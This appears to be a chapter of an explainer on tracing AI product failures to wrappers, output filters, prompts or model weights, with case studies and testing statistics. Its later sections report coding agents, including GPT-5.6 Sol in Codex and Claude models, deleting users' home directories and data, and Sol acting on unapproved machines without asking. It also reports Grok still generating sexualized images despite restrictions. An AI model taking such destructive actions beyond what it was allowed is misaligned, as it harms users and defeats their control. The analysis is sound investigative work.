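Like a bad system prompt, a wrapper fault tends to appear in one app, or one version of it, while the same model works normally when called directly through the API. The fault is easier to recognize when it depends on how someone uses the product. Trouble that begins after a long conversation suggests that the wrapper has cut or summarized the history, and trouble that begins after a break suggests that it resumes sessions incorrectly.

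Wrapper faults often disappear in a fresh session, so starting one is a quick test. It isn't conclusive, because a new session also removes misleading documents that the model read earlier and may send the user to a different server. Some wrapper faults also persist in a fresh session, including a bad effort setting, faulty memory and poor routing. A wrapper fault is much more likely if the problem returns every time a session passes a certain length or sits idle for an hour.

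Investigators can learn more when part of the wrapper runs on the user's machine. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that a Reddit user took apart the Claude Code program and traced sudden increases in token use to two caching bugs. ice-ice-bear's *Measuring Claude Code's Hidden Token Tax* (2026) describes an investigator who recorded 30,477 requests over 14 days using a proxy, a program between the app and Anthropic's servers. The investigator then ran a replacement test on the wrapper without the vendor's help, overriding one feature flag (a setting that turns parts of a program on or off), and two of the bugs stopped occurring.

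Such inspection can also help check a vendor's account, though the results can be ambiguous. InfoQ reports that a Reddit user found instructions to be brief in Claude Code's prompt after Anthropic said it had removed the length limits. But the user quoted "short and concise", which isn't in the limits Anthropic published, so this may have been a different instruction.

Outsiders can't inspect routing on the vendor's servers in this way. The Codex user learned about the switch to GPT-5.2 only because OpenAI's server put the model's name in its response. When ChatGPT's router broke in August 2025, users couldn't inspect it and learned the cause from Altman's post.

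## Output filters

An output filter can block a good answer from the model or let a harmful one through. Anyone tracing a failure to its source needs to distinguish these errors, because only the first originates in the filter.

### Word lists, classifiers and streaming checks

The simplest filter is a word list, which blocks any text containing a listed word or phrase, regardless of meaning. If the headphone shop put "kill" on its list, the filter would block "These headphones kill background noise."

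A classifier is a model trained to recognize categories such as hate speech or self-harm. It scores each text, and the product blocks text that scores above a threshold. A classifier would probably pass the sentence about noise. But it can miss harms that its categories or training examples don't cover well, such as implicit bias, according to *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026).

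Either kind can check the user's prompt, the model's answer or both. *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared these options on 1,250 test conversations, using a Microsoft filter. Checking only the answer gave users the most useful results, probably because the model responded safely to many prompts that a prompt filter would have blocked. Checking both blocked more harmful text. In an agent, a check on the answer can come too late, after a tool has acted.

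Chatbots usually display text while the model is still writing it, which makes checking harder. The usual method, according to *From Judgment to Interference* (2025), is to check the finished answer, but then the user has to wait for it. A filter that checks each token as it arrives has too little context, so it may flag "You should kill" before the sentence continues with "the frozen program". *SentGuard* (2026) reports that token-by-token checks produce frequent false alarms, and proposes checking each completed sentence before releasing it. The filter in *Predict, Don't React* (2026) scored 88.2 out of 100 on prompts and 81.9 on streamed answers, on a measure that penalizes both false alarms and misses. The prompts and answers were different texts, so unfinished sentences may not explain the whole gap.

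A product can also display the text immediately and delete it if the filter flags it, so an answer can disappear while someone is reading it.

### Wrong blocks and missed harm

An output filter produces a false positive when it blocks harmless text and a false negative when it lets harmful text through. Lowering a classifier's blocking threshold reduces false negatives but adds false positives.

When harmful messages are rare, most of the messages that even an accurate filter blocks can be harmless. Suppose a chatbot receives a million messages, of which one in 1,000 is harmful, and its filter catches 95% of the harmful messages and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones. The filter would block 950 harmful messages and 9,990 harmless ones.

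| | Messages | Blocked | Passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | 1,000 | 950 | 50 |
| Harmless | 999,000 | 9,990 | 989,010 |

The filter blocks 10,940 messages, and 91% of those blocks are mistakes. If it wrongly blocked only 0.1% of harmless messages, it would block 1,949 messages in total, and 999 of those blocks, just over half, would still be mistakes.

Vendors' real false-positive rates are hard to find, but *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie et al., 2025) gives a rough idea of how often products refuse ordinary text. The researchers asked models from OpenAI and DeepSeek to repeat Wikipedia passages related to 421 social and political topics, and refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%. These figures include both refusals by the models and blocks by filters.

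In a false negative, the filter misses harmful text that an earlier layer produced, but the filter may still be the only layer that changed. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 5 in every 1,000 requests of some kind, and the filter catches 90% of those answers. Users see 0.5 per 1,000. If the vendor raises the threshold and the filter then catches only 40%, users see 3 per 1,000, six times as many, with no change to the model. Restoring the old threshold would remove most of these answers, so a replacement test based only on what users see would point to the filter as the source. Comparing the text before and after filtering would show that the model had been writing such answers all along.

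### The name ChatGPT wouldn't print

In late November 2024, users found that ChatGPT couldn't say "David Mayer". A report in the AI Incident Database describes how the chatbot stopped partway through its answer, erased the text and displayed "I'm unable to produce a response." According to 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'*, including the name anywhere in a prompt ended the chat, and the names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, caused the same error.

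OpenAI said that "one of our tools mistakenly flagged" the name "David Mayer", and according to another report in the AI Incident Database, the tool had flagged it to protect privacy. Within days ChatGPT could say the name again, but other names still caused the error.

The behavior fits OpenAI's explanation. Many people are called David Mayer, and a model that had learned to protect one of them should have responded differently to questions about the others. A model also can't erase text it has already sent, because it only adds tokens. Users had little success working out why these names were on the list. A lawsuit against OpenAI cited both professors' work, but other authors cited there caused no error, according to tests in the AI Incident Database.

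### DeepSeek's two kinds of refusal

The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes its models' weights and runs the models in its own app, so outsiders can examine its models with and without its filters. Chinese regulations require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and a company can try to comply through training, filtering or both.

The filtering was easy to see in January 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that when someone asked about the significance of Tiananmen Square, the app began to write about the 1989 massacre, then deleted its answer and said the subject was beyond its scope. The German broadcaster DW got an answer about Taiwan's status that disappeared within seconds and was replaced with "Let's talk about something else."

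Many people concluded that the downloaded weights were uncensored. Fortune reported that a local copy did answer, but that copy was a distilled model, a smaller one with 8 billion weights that was trained on R1's outputs. Its weights differ from the full R1's, so this wasn't a clean test of removing the filter.

In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found that the full R1 also refuses when people run it privately. They collected about 10,030 prompts that R1 censored but three other models didn't treat as harmful. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but on these prompts it went straight to a stock reply, which was a patriotic statement in 97.3% of cases and an explicit refusal in the rest. Because the collection includes only prompts that R1 censored, it can't show how often R1 refuses political questions in general.

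*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) reports that independent groups have since reduced R1's political refusals by altering its weights, while largely preserving its other abilities. This is further evidence that some of the censorship came from training, and it contradicts the account CSET reported, that the refusals disappeared once people ran the weights themselves.

Tests through an API are harder to interpret. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models. DeepSeek refused about 36% of them in Chinese, while GPT-4o refused none. The API could have included a filter, so the refusals may have come from either the filter or the model. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek's reasoning contained sensitive terms missing from its final answers,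 which could also be due to either a filter or the model's training.

Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) provide the best measurement of the two parts in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*. In March 2025 they asked DeepSeek's app 80 sensitive questions in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese, five times each, and recorded the data passing between the browser and the server. A normal answer ended with the label "stop", while a blocked one ended with "content_filter".

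A filter blocked 230 of the 1,200 attempts (19%). About 62% of these blocks came after the answer had begun, and the browser had often received nearly all of the text before the app hid it. In another 36 cases (3%), the model wrote a complete refusal that began "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question." The same sentence appears in an example that Naseh and colleagues got from R1's weights. The app was running DeepSeek-V3, not R1, but the match still suggests the sentence came from training.

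| Where people tested | What they found | Likely cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| App | Answers that appeared and then vanished | Filter |
| App | A fixed refusal with a normal ending | Weights |
| API | Refusals of about 36% of political questions in Chinese | Filter or weights |
| Full R1, run privately | Stock replies without reasoning | Weights |

The filter therefore caused far more of the app's outright refusals than training did. But the 3% understates the effect of training, because it leaves out slanted answers, which were much more common than explicit refusals in R1's replies, and because some blocks stopped the question before the model could respond.

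DeepSeek's prompt filter blocked the same questions in all five runs, but blocks on answers were less consistent. Across the five Chinese services in the study, only 29 of the 349 questions that triggered a block on the answer did so every time. The model's wording varies between runs, so a filter that always applies the same rule can still block some answers to a question and let others through.

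Some of the blocked text was plainly harmless. Alibaba's Qwen service answered "Who is the leader of China?" correctly, then replaced the answer with a content warning. DeepSeek's app also blocked its answer to this question in at least four of five runs in each language. Most people would call these false positives, though the companies may have wanted to block any mention of Xi Jinping.

### Restrictions on Grok's images

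In January 2026, people used Grok to turn photographs of women and children into sexualized images. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that X announced restrictions on January 14. The company said it had introduced "technological measures" to stop Grok's account from editing real people into revealing clothing. It also blocked users from generating such images in places where they were illegal, and xAI limited image creation and editing to paying subscribers.

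The location and payment rules limit access, and they can't be in the weights because the weights are the same for every user. X didn't say how it had stopped the editing, but it could have used a filter, a new instruction or further training.

Reuters reporters then tested Grok with photos of themselves and one another, telling it that the people shown hadn't consented. According to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, the chatbot produced sexualized images for 45 of 55 prompts in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January, although Grok's public account on X had largely stopped producing them. The fall from 82% to 67% could be due to chance. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused identical or nearly identical requests.

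The difference between the public account and the chatbot suggests that the company restricted one of them instead of fixing a model behind both. If so, the restrictions hid the fault in only one product. The two products may have used different models, though.

### How to recognize a filter

Text that vanishes mid-answer is the strongest sign of an output filter, since software other than the model must have removed it. Fixed wording is weaker evidence, because filters usually give the same message every time, but DeepSeek's trained refusal did too. In DeepSeek's app, a block on the prompt could also look the same as a trained refusal, and Ablove and colleagues needed the recorded data to tell the two apart.

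An API may report the block directly. Dai and colleagues found that DeepSeek's API returns error 400 with the message "Content Exists Risk". Microsoft's Azure service also returned error 400, with a message about its content policy, when a prompt asked how to hunt down a human. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) counts that block as a refusal but records separately that a filter caused it. This is good practice because a study of a model's trained behavior would otherwise include the effects of its host's filter. Error 400 alone doesn't show that a filter blocked the prompt, since it can also mean that the request was badly formed. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) treats 400 errors from Qwen3 Max as evidence of filtering because they occurred on sensitive prompts.

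The code of a product's web page sometimes reveals a filter. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) reports that the code of Copilot's page suggested Microsoft had added a separate block on election questions in May 2024.

A refusal triggered by a particular string, whatever the sentence means, suggests a word list. Ablove and colleagues found that every question blocked at the prompt stage contained a word or combination of words that triggered the block by itself. DeepSeek's prompt filter also blocked largely different questions in English and Chinese, as separate word lists would. An undertrained token can also make one string fail, but it usually causes a strange answer rather than a standard error message.

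Some filters leave none of these signs. Hu and colleagues tested a system that rewrites a flagged answer, checks the new version and shows it to the user if it passes. The system intervened in 120 test conversations (9.6%) and produced an answer that passed the filter in 117 of them. A user would see fluent text with no warning or error. Some rewrites on sensitive subjects left out information about getting help, and a user who noticed would naturally blame the model. Rerouting a conversation to another model, as Codex did, can be just as hard to notice. When Grok didn't comply with the Reuters reporters' requests, it sometimes returned pictures of different people, and the reporters couldn't always tell why.

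A filter that the vendor has switched off is even harder to detect, because the user sees only the model's own text. Repeated tests can show that something changed. Dai and colleagues tested every two weeks and saw GPT-4.1's refusals of material about Israel rise substantially in August 2025 without an announcement. Such tests would also show a fall in refusals if a vendor removed a filter, but new weights or a new system prompt could cause the same fall.

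## Failures with more than one cause

Vendors often change several layers at about the same time, and some failures happen only when more than one of those changes is present. Such a failure may not have a single layer as its cause.

Suppose the headphone shop switches its assistant to a new model and rewrites the system prompt in the same week. Afterwards, in 6% of conversations, the assistant promises refunds that the shop doesn't give. An engineer runs all four combinations of model and prompt on the same questions and counts these promises.

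| | Old prompt | New prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old model | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| New model | 0.2% | 6% |

Restoring either the old prompt or the old model removes nearly all of the 5.9-point rise. Restoring the old prompt cuts the rate from 6% to 0.2%, a drop of 5.8 points, and restoring the old model instead cuts it to 0.3%, a drop of 5.7 points. Either result alone would look like proof that the change it reversed was the sole cause. The two drops add up to 11.5 points, almost twice the actual rise, because both include the harm that needed both changes.

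Starting from the old product gives the opposite impression. The new prompt alone adds 0.2 points and the new model alone adds 0.1, so an engineer who tested each change separately before launch would probably have approved both. The other 5.6 points appear only when the two changes are combined, an effect statisticians call an interaction. Multiplying the separate effects doesn't explain the increase either. The new prompt triples the rate and the new model doubles it, which would give 0.6%, a tenth of the real figure.

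Timing can also mislead people about the cause. When a failure requires both a prompt change and a model change, the failure rate jumps only after the second change, so people blame that one. If the shop changes the prompt on Monday and the model on Thursday, they blame the model.

### Dividing the rise between two changes

The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, divides a joint result by averaging each change's effect over every order in which the changes could have happened. With two changes there are only two orders:

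Prompt: ½ × [(0.3 − 0.1) + (6 − 0.2)] = ½ × (0.2 + 5.8) = 3.0 points

Model: ½ × [(0.2 − 0.1) + (6 − 0.3)] = ½ × (0.1 + 5.7) = 2.9 points

The shares add up to exactly 5.9, and they don't depend on which change the shop made first. A vendor that shipped five changes at once could use the same method to rank them, but it would have to test 32 combinations.

The split is a poor measure of responsibility. Each change's share is its effect alone plus half of the 5.6 points that required both changes, so the shares are nearly equal mainly because the method divides an interaction equally. The split also depends on how the engineer counts the changes. Suppose the new prompt contains two new lines, and the 5.6 points appear only when both lines and the new model are present. If the engineer counts each line as a separate change, the method divides those points three ways and the model's share drops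 from 2.9 to about 2.0, even though the product is the same.

The four rates also don't show which layer is at fault. If the new prompt asks for a generous tone, the fault is in the new model, because a sound model would comply without inventing refunds. But the new model may just be better at following a bad instruction, if the prompt tells the assistant to agree to whatever the customer asks. The table fits both explanations equally well, so someone has to read the prompt and decide what a reasonable model should do with it.

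### The file deletions of July 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and its flagship version, Sol, on July 9, 2026. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) reports that within days of the release, three developers said Sol had destroyed their data while working in Codex. Joey Kudish said it finished his task correctly, then began an unrequested cleanup that started deleting his home directory, the folder that holds a user's own files. Bruno Lemos said he lost the contents of a live database when the model ran tests that emptied its tables. Matt Shumer said he lost almost all the files on his Mac.

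The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* (2026) gives more detail on Shumer's case. A sub-agent that the main agent had assigned to review work reportedly got the value of $HOME wrong and ran a command that deletes a folder and everything in it. On Mac and Linux, $HOME stands for the location of the home directory.

Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, confirmed this kind of error in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. The model tried to point $HOME to a temporary folder, then deleted the user's real home folder by mistake. This could happen if an agent sets $HOME to a temporary folder, runs a test there, and cleans up by deleting $HOME in a new session, where the change no longer applies and $HOME points to the user's own folder.

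The explanation fits Shumer's report and perhaps Kudish's, in which a sub-agent received a wrong or incomplete path. It doesn't fit Lemos's, where the damage came from running the wrong tests.

Sottiaux added that the deletions most commonly happened in full-access mode, without the sandbox or auto-review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the available modes. Codex's default mode often stops to ask for approval, and full access removes both the interruptions and the oversight. In auto-review, which OpenAI added in April 2026, a separate agent approves or denies actions that would cross the sandbox's boundary.

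### The case against the model

OpenAI had found related behavior before the launch. For its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company took records of its staff's coding sessions, cut them off partway, and had both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol continue from the same points. Another model simulated the tools' responses. Sol took more actions than GPT-5.5 that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

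This was a replacement test on the model, because both models continued from the same text. The simulation was fairly realistic. A judge comparing simulated continuations with real ones mistook the simulated one for the real one 42% of the time, where 50% would be chance. Monitoring of Sol's actual use inside OpenAI showed an increase of similar size, though the company says the absolute rates remained low.

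One internal case closely resembles the later reports. A user approved deleting remote virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. Sol couldn't find them where it looked, so it substituted machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, stopped programs running on them and removed working folders. It later acknowledged that unsaved work might be gone. OpenAI attributes such behavior to eagerness to finish the task and a tendency to treat anything not clearly forbidden as allowed.

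The model was also supposed to avoid this. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex*, the system card for an earlier coding model, lists destructive actions among the risks to address through model training, and warns that even a simple instruction like "clean the folder" can hide a dangerous command. Full-access mode existed before GPT-5.6, so the mode alone doesn't explain why several complaints came within days of the new model's release.

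### The case against the product

Other models have made the same mistake. In December 2025 Claude Code erased most of a user's Mac with a command that listed three project folders and then the home directory, according to the log explanation Willison (2025) quotes. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user says that Codex with GPT-5.4 was supposed to remove unnecessary files from one project but deleted 700 gigabytes from the main drive. After OpenAI replaced GPT-5.6, lasertiger reported similar destruction with GPT-6 Sol in *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*. The weights differed, but in each case the product let an agent's commands reach things the user had never meant to put at risk.

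Vaughan (2026), in *The Agentic Blast Radius*, argues that missing protection was the common factor, because none of the reported deletions happened behind Codex's sandbox or its approval prompts. This is a good reason to use a sandbox but weaker evidence about the cause, since a working sandbox would stop these deletions however careless the model was. Reports on social media also can't show whether GPT-5.6 made the mistake more often than earlier models, because nobody knows how many sessions each model ran without protection.

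The system prompt may also have mattered. OpenAI had deployed earlier models with extra instructions to be cautious about overwriting a user's data. It trained GPT-5.6 to do without them, partly so the model could work more independently. On a test that requires finishing a task without overwriting the user's changes, Sol scored 0.83 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.88. On a stricter measure that also requires a correct solution, both scored 0.44.

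Those numbers are hard to interpret because OpenAI's table doesn't show whether GPT-5.5 had its cautious instructions during the test. If it didn't, Sol's weights are slightly worse at this, but if it did, Sol came close without them and its weights may be better. OpenAI also observed that system prompts calling for persistence could worsen Sol's overreach, so at least part of the problem seems to be an interaction like the one in the shop's table.

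### A test that would separate them

A useful experiment would run GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks, with and without the cautious instructions, in disposable virtual machines with full access. It should count every attempt to delete something outside the task, because counting only successful deletions would make any model look careful inside a sandbox. If Sol made many more attempts than GPT-5.5 under both prompts, the fault would be in its weights. If both models made more attempts without the instructions, the missing instructions would matter for either model. If only Sol made more attempts without them, the model and the prompt would be interacting. Repeating the runs with auto-review on would show how many attempts the product could have stopped.

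The tasks would have to make the mistake more likely, for example by requiring a temporary home directory. If a model makes it once in 10,000 ordinary sessions on average, there is a 37% chance that 10,000 such sessions won't include it.

On the published evidence, the model introduced the fault and the product made it possible. A user who grants full access accepts more risk but doesn't ask the model to delete their home directory. Sottiaux conceded as much in a statement quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026), writing that even in full-access mode this was "not how we want the system to behave".

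OpenAI's repairs covered three layers. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* lists an instruction not to reuse system variables such as $HOME, stronger automatic checks on risky deletions, and additional reinforcement learning against destructive behavior. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) reports that Codex now verifies the target of a deletion command first. OpenAI also fixed a fault in the wrapper that could turn on full-access mode and remove protection without the user choosing it, though Shumer acknowledged that he had been using the mode.

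Changing everything at once is sensible when users are losing files. But if the deletions stop, outsiders won't know which fix worked, just as the GPT-4o rollback didn't show which reward had caused the flattery.

### A safety measure that changed the model

An August 2026 case in which a Claude user lost his files is even harder to assign to one layer. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes how Sebastien Guillemot asked Claude Fable for a script that would give each of his agents its own temporary folder and clean it up afterwards. Fable decided to have a new copy of itself review the script. Anthropic's software flagged the work as risky and switched the session to an older model, Opus 5, and then to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 ran the safety test, and a mix-up between variables led it to erase the home directory.

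Guillemot (2026), in *Bad news*, blamed Fable for the accident, but Opus 4.8 was running when it happened. Fable had written the script and started the review. The wrapper then switched to Opus 4.8, a weaker model, in the middle of a dangerous task, and nothing kept the test away from real files. Tom's Hardware suggests that the switch may have contributed. A single accident can't show whether it did, so testing this would require replaying the session many times with and without the switch.

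### The search for ghosts in Codex

Investigators can also find several faults, fix them all, and still not know what users were complaining about. Complaints about Codex increased around September 15, 2025, when OpenAI launched a new model, GPT-5-Codex. OpenAI's usage figures showed no obvious problem, but Tibo Sottiaux and his team still assigned a group of engineers to spend a week working full-time to come up with possible causes and test each one. They published the results on October 31 as *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025).

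The team first made the product easier to investigate. All OpenAI employees switched to the setup customers used, which avoided the problem that later delayed Anthropic's search in Claude Code. Engineers removed more than 60 feature flags, which left fewer variations to consider. A new feedback command let them trace a bad conversation to the hardware that produced it, and they went through more than 100 reports a day.

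| Suspect | How the team tested it | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hardware | Evaluations on each type, plus a statistical model of which users kept coming back | Slightly worse performance on some older machines, which the team removed |
| Compaction | Evaluations of sessions with different numbers of summaries | Performance fell with each one, and a growing share of sessions used it |
| File-editing tool | Reading user reports | After a failed edit, the model sometimes deleted the file and re-created it |
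| Slow responses | Latency records and individual sessions | No general slowdown, but the model retried tasks with ever longer time limits |
| Constrained sampling | Inspecting the implementation and matching it to user reports | A bug that made the model switch languages in mid-sentence |
| The API between Codex and the model | Review of over 100 code changes and comparison of raw tokens across several months | Two extra line breaks around the tool descriptions, with no effect on performance |
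| Codex versions | Evaluations of every version from 0.40 on | No decline |
| Web search | Evaluations of its effect | No contribution to a decline |
| System prompt | Evaluations of two months of changes | No contribution to a decline |

The constrained-sampling bug was in the inference code. Constrained sampling limits the model to tokens that fit a required format, such as a valid tool call. The bug produced token sequences unlike those the model had learned from, and in one example an English answer about a seeding script continued in Korean. A different bug had caused a similar symptom a few weeks earlier, when stray Thai and Chinese characters appeared in Claude's answers.

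The problem affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. If it occurred independently across sessions, a programmer with 100 sessions had at most a 22% chance of encountering it. That rate is high enough to produce vivid complaints, but too low to cause a steady decline for everyone.

More frequent compaction could make Codex seem worse even if the model, prompt and code stay the same. Suppose the agent succeeds at 80% of tasks in sessions without compaction and 60% in sessions with it. If the share of sessions with compaction grows from 10% to 30%, the overall success rate falls from 78% to 74%. The team also noticed users connecting more outside tools to Codex, while the team's evaluations favored simple setups.

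Sottiaux's team concluded that no single large cause existed, only a combination of changing behavior and smaller faults. That may well be right, but the evidence is mostly that the team found nothing bigger. The team didn't estimate how much each fault contributed, so nobody can check whether they add up to the decline that users described. Its published list also includes no test of the previous model in the current product, although complaints had increased around a model launch. The statistical analysis included the model as one factor, but people who choose a new model may differ from those who don't.

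The search also missed a fault. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, an account by the outside developer johnzfitch, traces it to a security measure in version 0.43, released on October 1, 2025. When Codex started another program, it silently removed settings that tell the program where to find certain libraries. On some computers, programs then used much slower methods. A test calculation took 2.71 seconds inside Codex with the fault and 0.24 seconds without it. The developer reported the cause in January 2026. OpenAI merged a fix the next day and credited the report.

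OpenAI had tested the affected versions in October and found no decline, probably because its test machines didn't depend on those settings. The fault can't explain complaints from September, and it affected only some setups, but it may have distorted one of the findings. The team attributed the long waits to the model repeatedly retrying tasks with longer time limits, but for some users the model may have been reacting to programs that really had become slow.

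### When one layer hides another's fault

In the shop's table, the old prompt and the old model may each have prevented failures that the other would have allowed. Suppose the old prompt contained the line "never promise a refund", and the old model rarely promised one anyway. Either safeguard alone would prevent almost all such promises. The person rewriting the prompt tested the old model without the line, saw almost no harm, and deleted the line. The person choosing the new model tested it with the old prompt and also saw almost no harm. The 6% appeared when both safeguards were gone.

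One layer can compensate for a fault in another, hiding it until someone removes the workaround. Codex's instruction not to mention goblins hides a habit in the model's weights. Moonshot's restriction on tool names hides a fault in K2, and Anthropic's sampling workaround hid a compiler fault for months.

A deleted prompt line can make the result of a replacement test misleading, as a changed filter threshold can. Restoring the line stops the failures, so the prompt looks like the only cause, but a sound model wouldn't have needed the line.

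Some instructions that prevent harm, however, belong in the prompt and are not patches. OpenAI trains its models to follow a policy on when to ask the user for confirmation, and puts the policy in the system message so that it can update the rules quickly. If the model makes a purchase without asking because someone left the policy out, the fault is in the prompt, since the model was trained to follow a policy supplied there. The cautious instructions for earlier Codex models are harder to classify. OpenAI's decision to train GPT-5.6 to work without them suggests that it had come to think caution should be trained into the model.

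Filters can hide faults more completely than prompts, because they work whether or not the model follows instructions. OpenAI says the cybersecurity safeguards around GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for previous models. They include classifiers that monitor the model as it generates an answer and can stop it. A tester who used only the finished product could see fewer harmful answers and wrongly conclude that the weights had become safer.

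The remedy is to test the weights alone as well. OpenAI runs its evaluations of disallowed content without the safeguards, and these revealed a decline in one category. On deliberately difficult prompts about gore, Sol avoided prohibited output 71% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-5.5 and 59% for the smallest version of GPT-5.6. ChatGPT adds protections for users it classifies as under 18, so some of those users would never see the difference. But some faults appear only with a particular prompt, as in Dubiński and colleagues' tests, so a vendor also needs to test the combination it is about to release.

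### Is the model rarely at fault?

Many well-documented failures began with a change outside the weights, including the decline of Claude Code in 2026 and the three infrastructure bugs of 2025. It's reasonable to conclude that the model is rarely at fault, if that means new weights are often not what changed. When a product fails overnight and the vendor hasn't replaced the model, something else must have set off the failure.

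The weights may still be at fault. xAI's tests after Grok's July 2025 posts didn't settle whether Grok's were. In the shop's case, someone who tested only the prompts could call the cause independent of the model, but they would miss that the old model barely reacted to the new prompt.

The public record probably also undercounts faults in the weights. Vendors can reverse a change to a prompt or a wrapper within hours, so they try that first. If the symptom disappears, they have less reason to examine the model. A fault that a prompt or filter hides isn't counted, and when someone removes that prompt or filter, the resulting failure looks like it was caused by a bad edit.

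The reverse error is as easy to make with Codex. Someone who saw only the deletions could blame GPT-5.6 for everything and miss the accidental route into full-access mode, and in 2025 people may have blamed the model's persistence for slow programs. A fair count would record whether each incident would also have happened with a different model in the same product, and with the same model in a different product, but vendors seldom publish either result.

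## Tests that outsiders can run

An outside investigator can't replace a layer in someone else's product, but can often reach the same model by two routes that share some layers. Sending the same questions by both routes is a rough version of the replacement test. Five such comparisons require only an account and an API key.

| Comparison | What should stay the same | What may differ |
| --- | --- | --- |
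| App and API | Weights | System prompt, retrieved text, tool outputs, wrapper, filter, sometimes the servers |
| Search on and search off | Weights, inference code, filter | Retrieved text, tool descriptions, often the system prompt |
| Fresh session and long session | Weights, system prompt | History, summaries, documents read earlier, the server |
| One host and another | Weights, if the model is open | Inference code, chat template, hidden instructions, filter |
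| One date and another | Weights, if the API offers dated versions | Every other layer, and the web pages a search finds |

The middle column isn't guaranteed. In 2025 ChatGPT ran its own version of GPT-4o, and Anthropic uses a different version of Claude's system prompt when search is on. If a fault goes away when a user turns search off, the cause could be a web page or a line found only in the search version of the prompt. An investigator with API access can leave search off and paste the page into the message. If the fault returns, the page is enough to trigger it.

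When a fault appears through only one route, something in the right-hand column triggered it, though the underlying cause may still be in the weights. If the fault is equally common in the app and through the bare API, it probably doesn't depend on the app's system prompt or wrapper.

The comparisons work best in sequence. Suppose the headphone shop's assistant promises 30 days in the app, but the same model gives the right answer through the API when the investigator includes the current policy page. Adding the shop's leaked system prompt changes nothing. Adding an old copy of the policy page next to the current one brings the error back. The old page is now the most likely cause, although the test doesn't show that the app ever retrieved it.

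### How many questions to ask

Comparing how often a fault appears by each route can take many queries. For two failure rates p₁ and p₂, the number of queries needed on each side is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if nothing differs, the test raises a false alarm one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test misses a real difference of that size one time in five. To detect a rise from 1% to 3%, the investigator needs 7.85 × 0.039 / 0.0004, or about 765 queries per group, which would produce about 8 failures in one group and 23 in the other. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 queries per group, and a rise from 1% to 10% takes about 100.

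Sometimes the fault never appears. If its true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent queries is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n. So 300 clean answers rule out only rates above about 1%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a fault that occurs once in 10,000 queries takes about 30,000 clean answers.

The risk of a false alarm also grows with the number of behaviors an investigator checks. Someone who checks 20 unrelated behaviors at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The usual remedy is to choose one behavior before testing, or to treat the first round as a search and confirm any finding with new queries.

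### Why 765 queries may count as far fewer

These calculations assume that queries are independent, which is often untrue of commercial products. With sticky routing, one account's requests tend to reach the same server, so all 765 queries could test a single machine.

A standard correction for correlated results divides the number of queries by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of queries in each session and ρ is the correlation between results in the same session. With 50 queries per session and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 5.9, so 765 queries provide about as much information as 130 independent ones. Testers therefore learn more by opening new sessions than by adding queries to each session.

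Split tests cause a similar problem, because vendors often try a change on a small share of users, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o. If 10% of accounts get the new version, an investigator with one account has a 90% chance of missing it, however many questions they ask. They would need 29 accounts for a 95% chance that at least one gets it. Two users can also report opposite results and both be right, because they may have different versions.

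A careful investigator spreads the queries over several accounts, sessions and times of day, and alternates between the app and the API. If the investigator sent all the app queries on Monday and all the API queries on Tuesday, a difference in the results could come from the route or from something that changed overnight.

### Comparing whole answers

Counting failures works only when the investigator knows which failures to look for. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduced a more general test, which checks whether two sources produce the same distribution of answers. The sources can be a host and a trusted copy of the model, or the same API on two dates.

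The test collects answers to the same prompts from both sources and measures how similar they are. If P and Q are the two sources, y and y′ are two answers from P, and z and z′ are two answers from Q, the maximum mean discrepancy is

MMD(P, Q) = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

E means the average, and k measures the similarity of two answers to the same prompt. The formula adds the average similarities within each source, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the sources. If P and Q are the same, answers from different sources are on average as similar as answers from the same source, so the result is zero.

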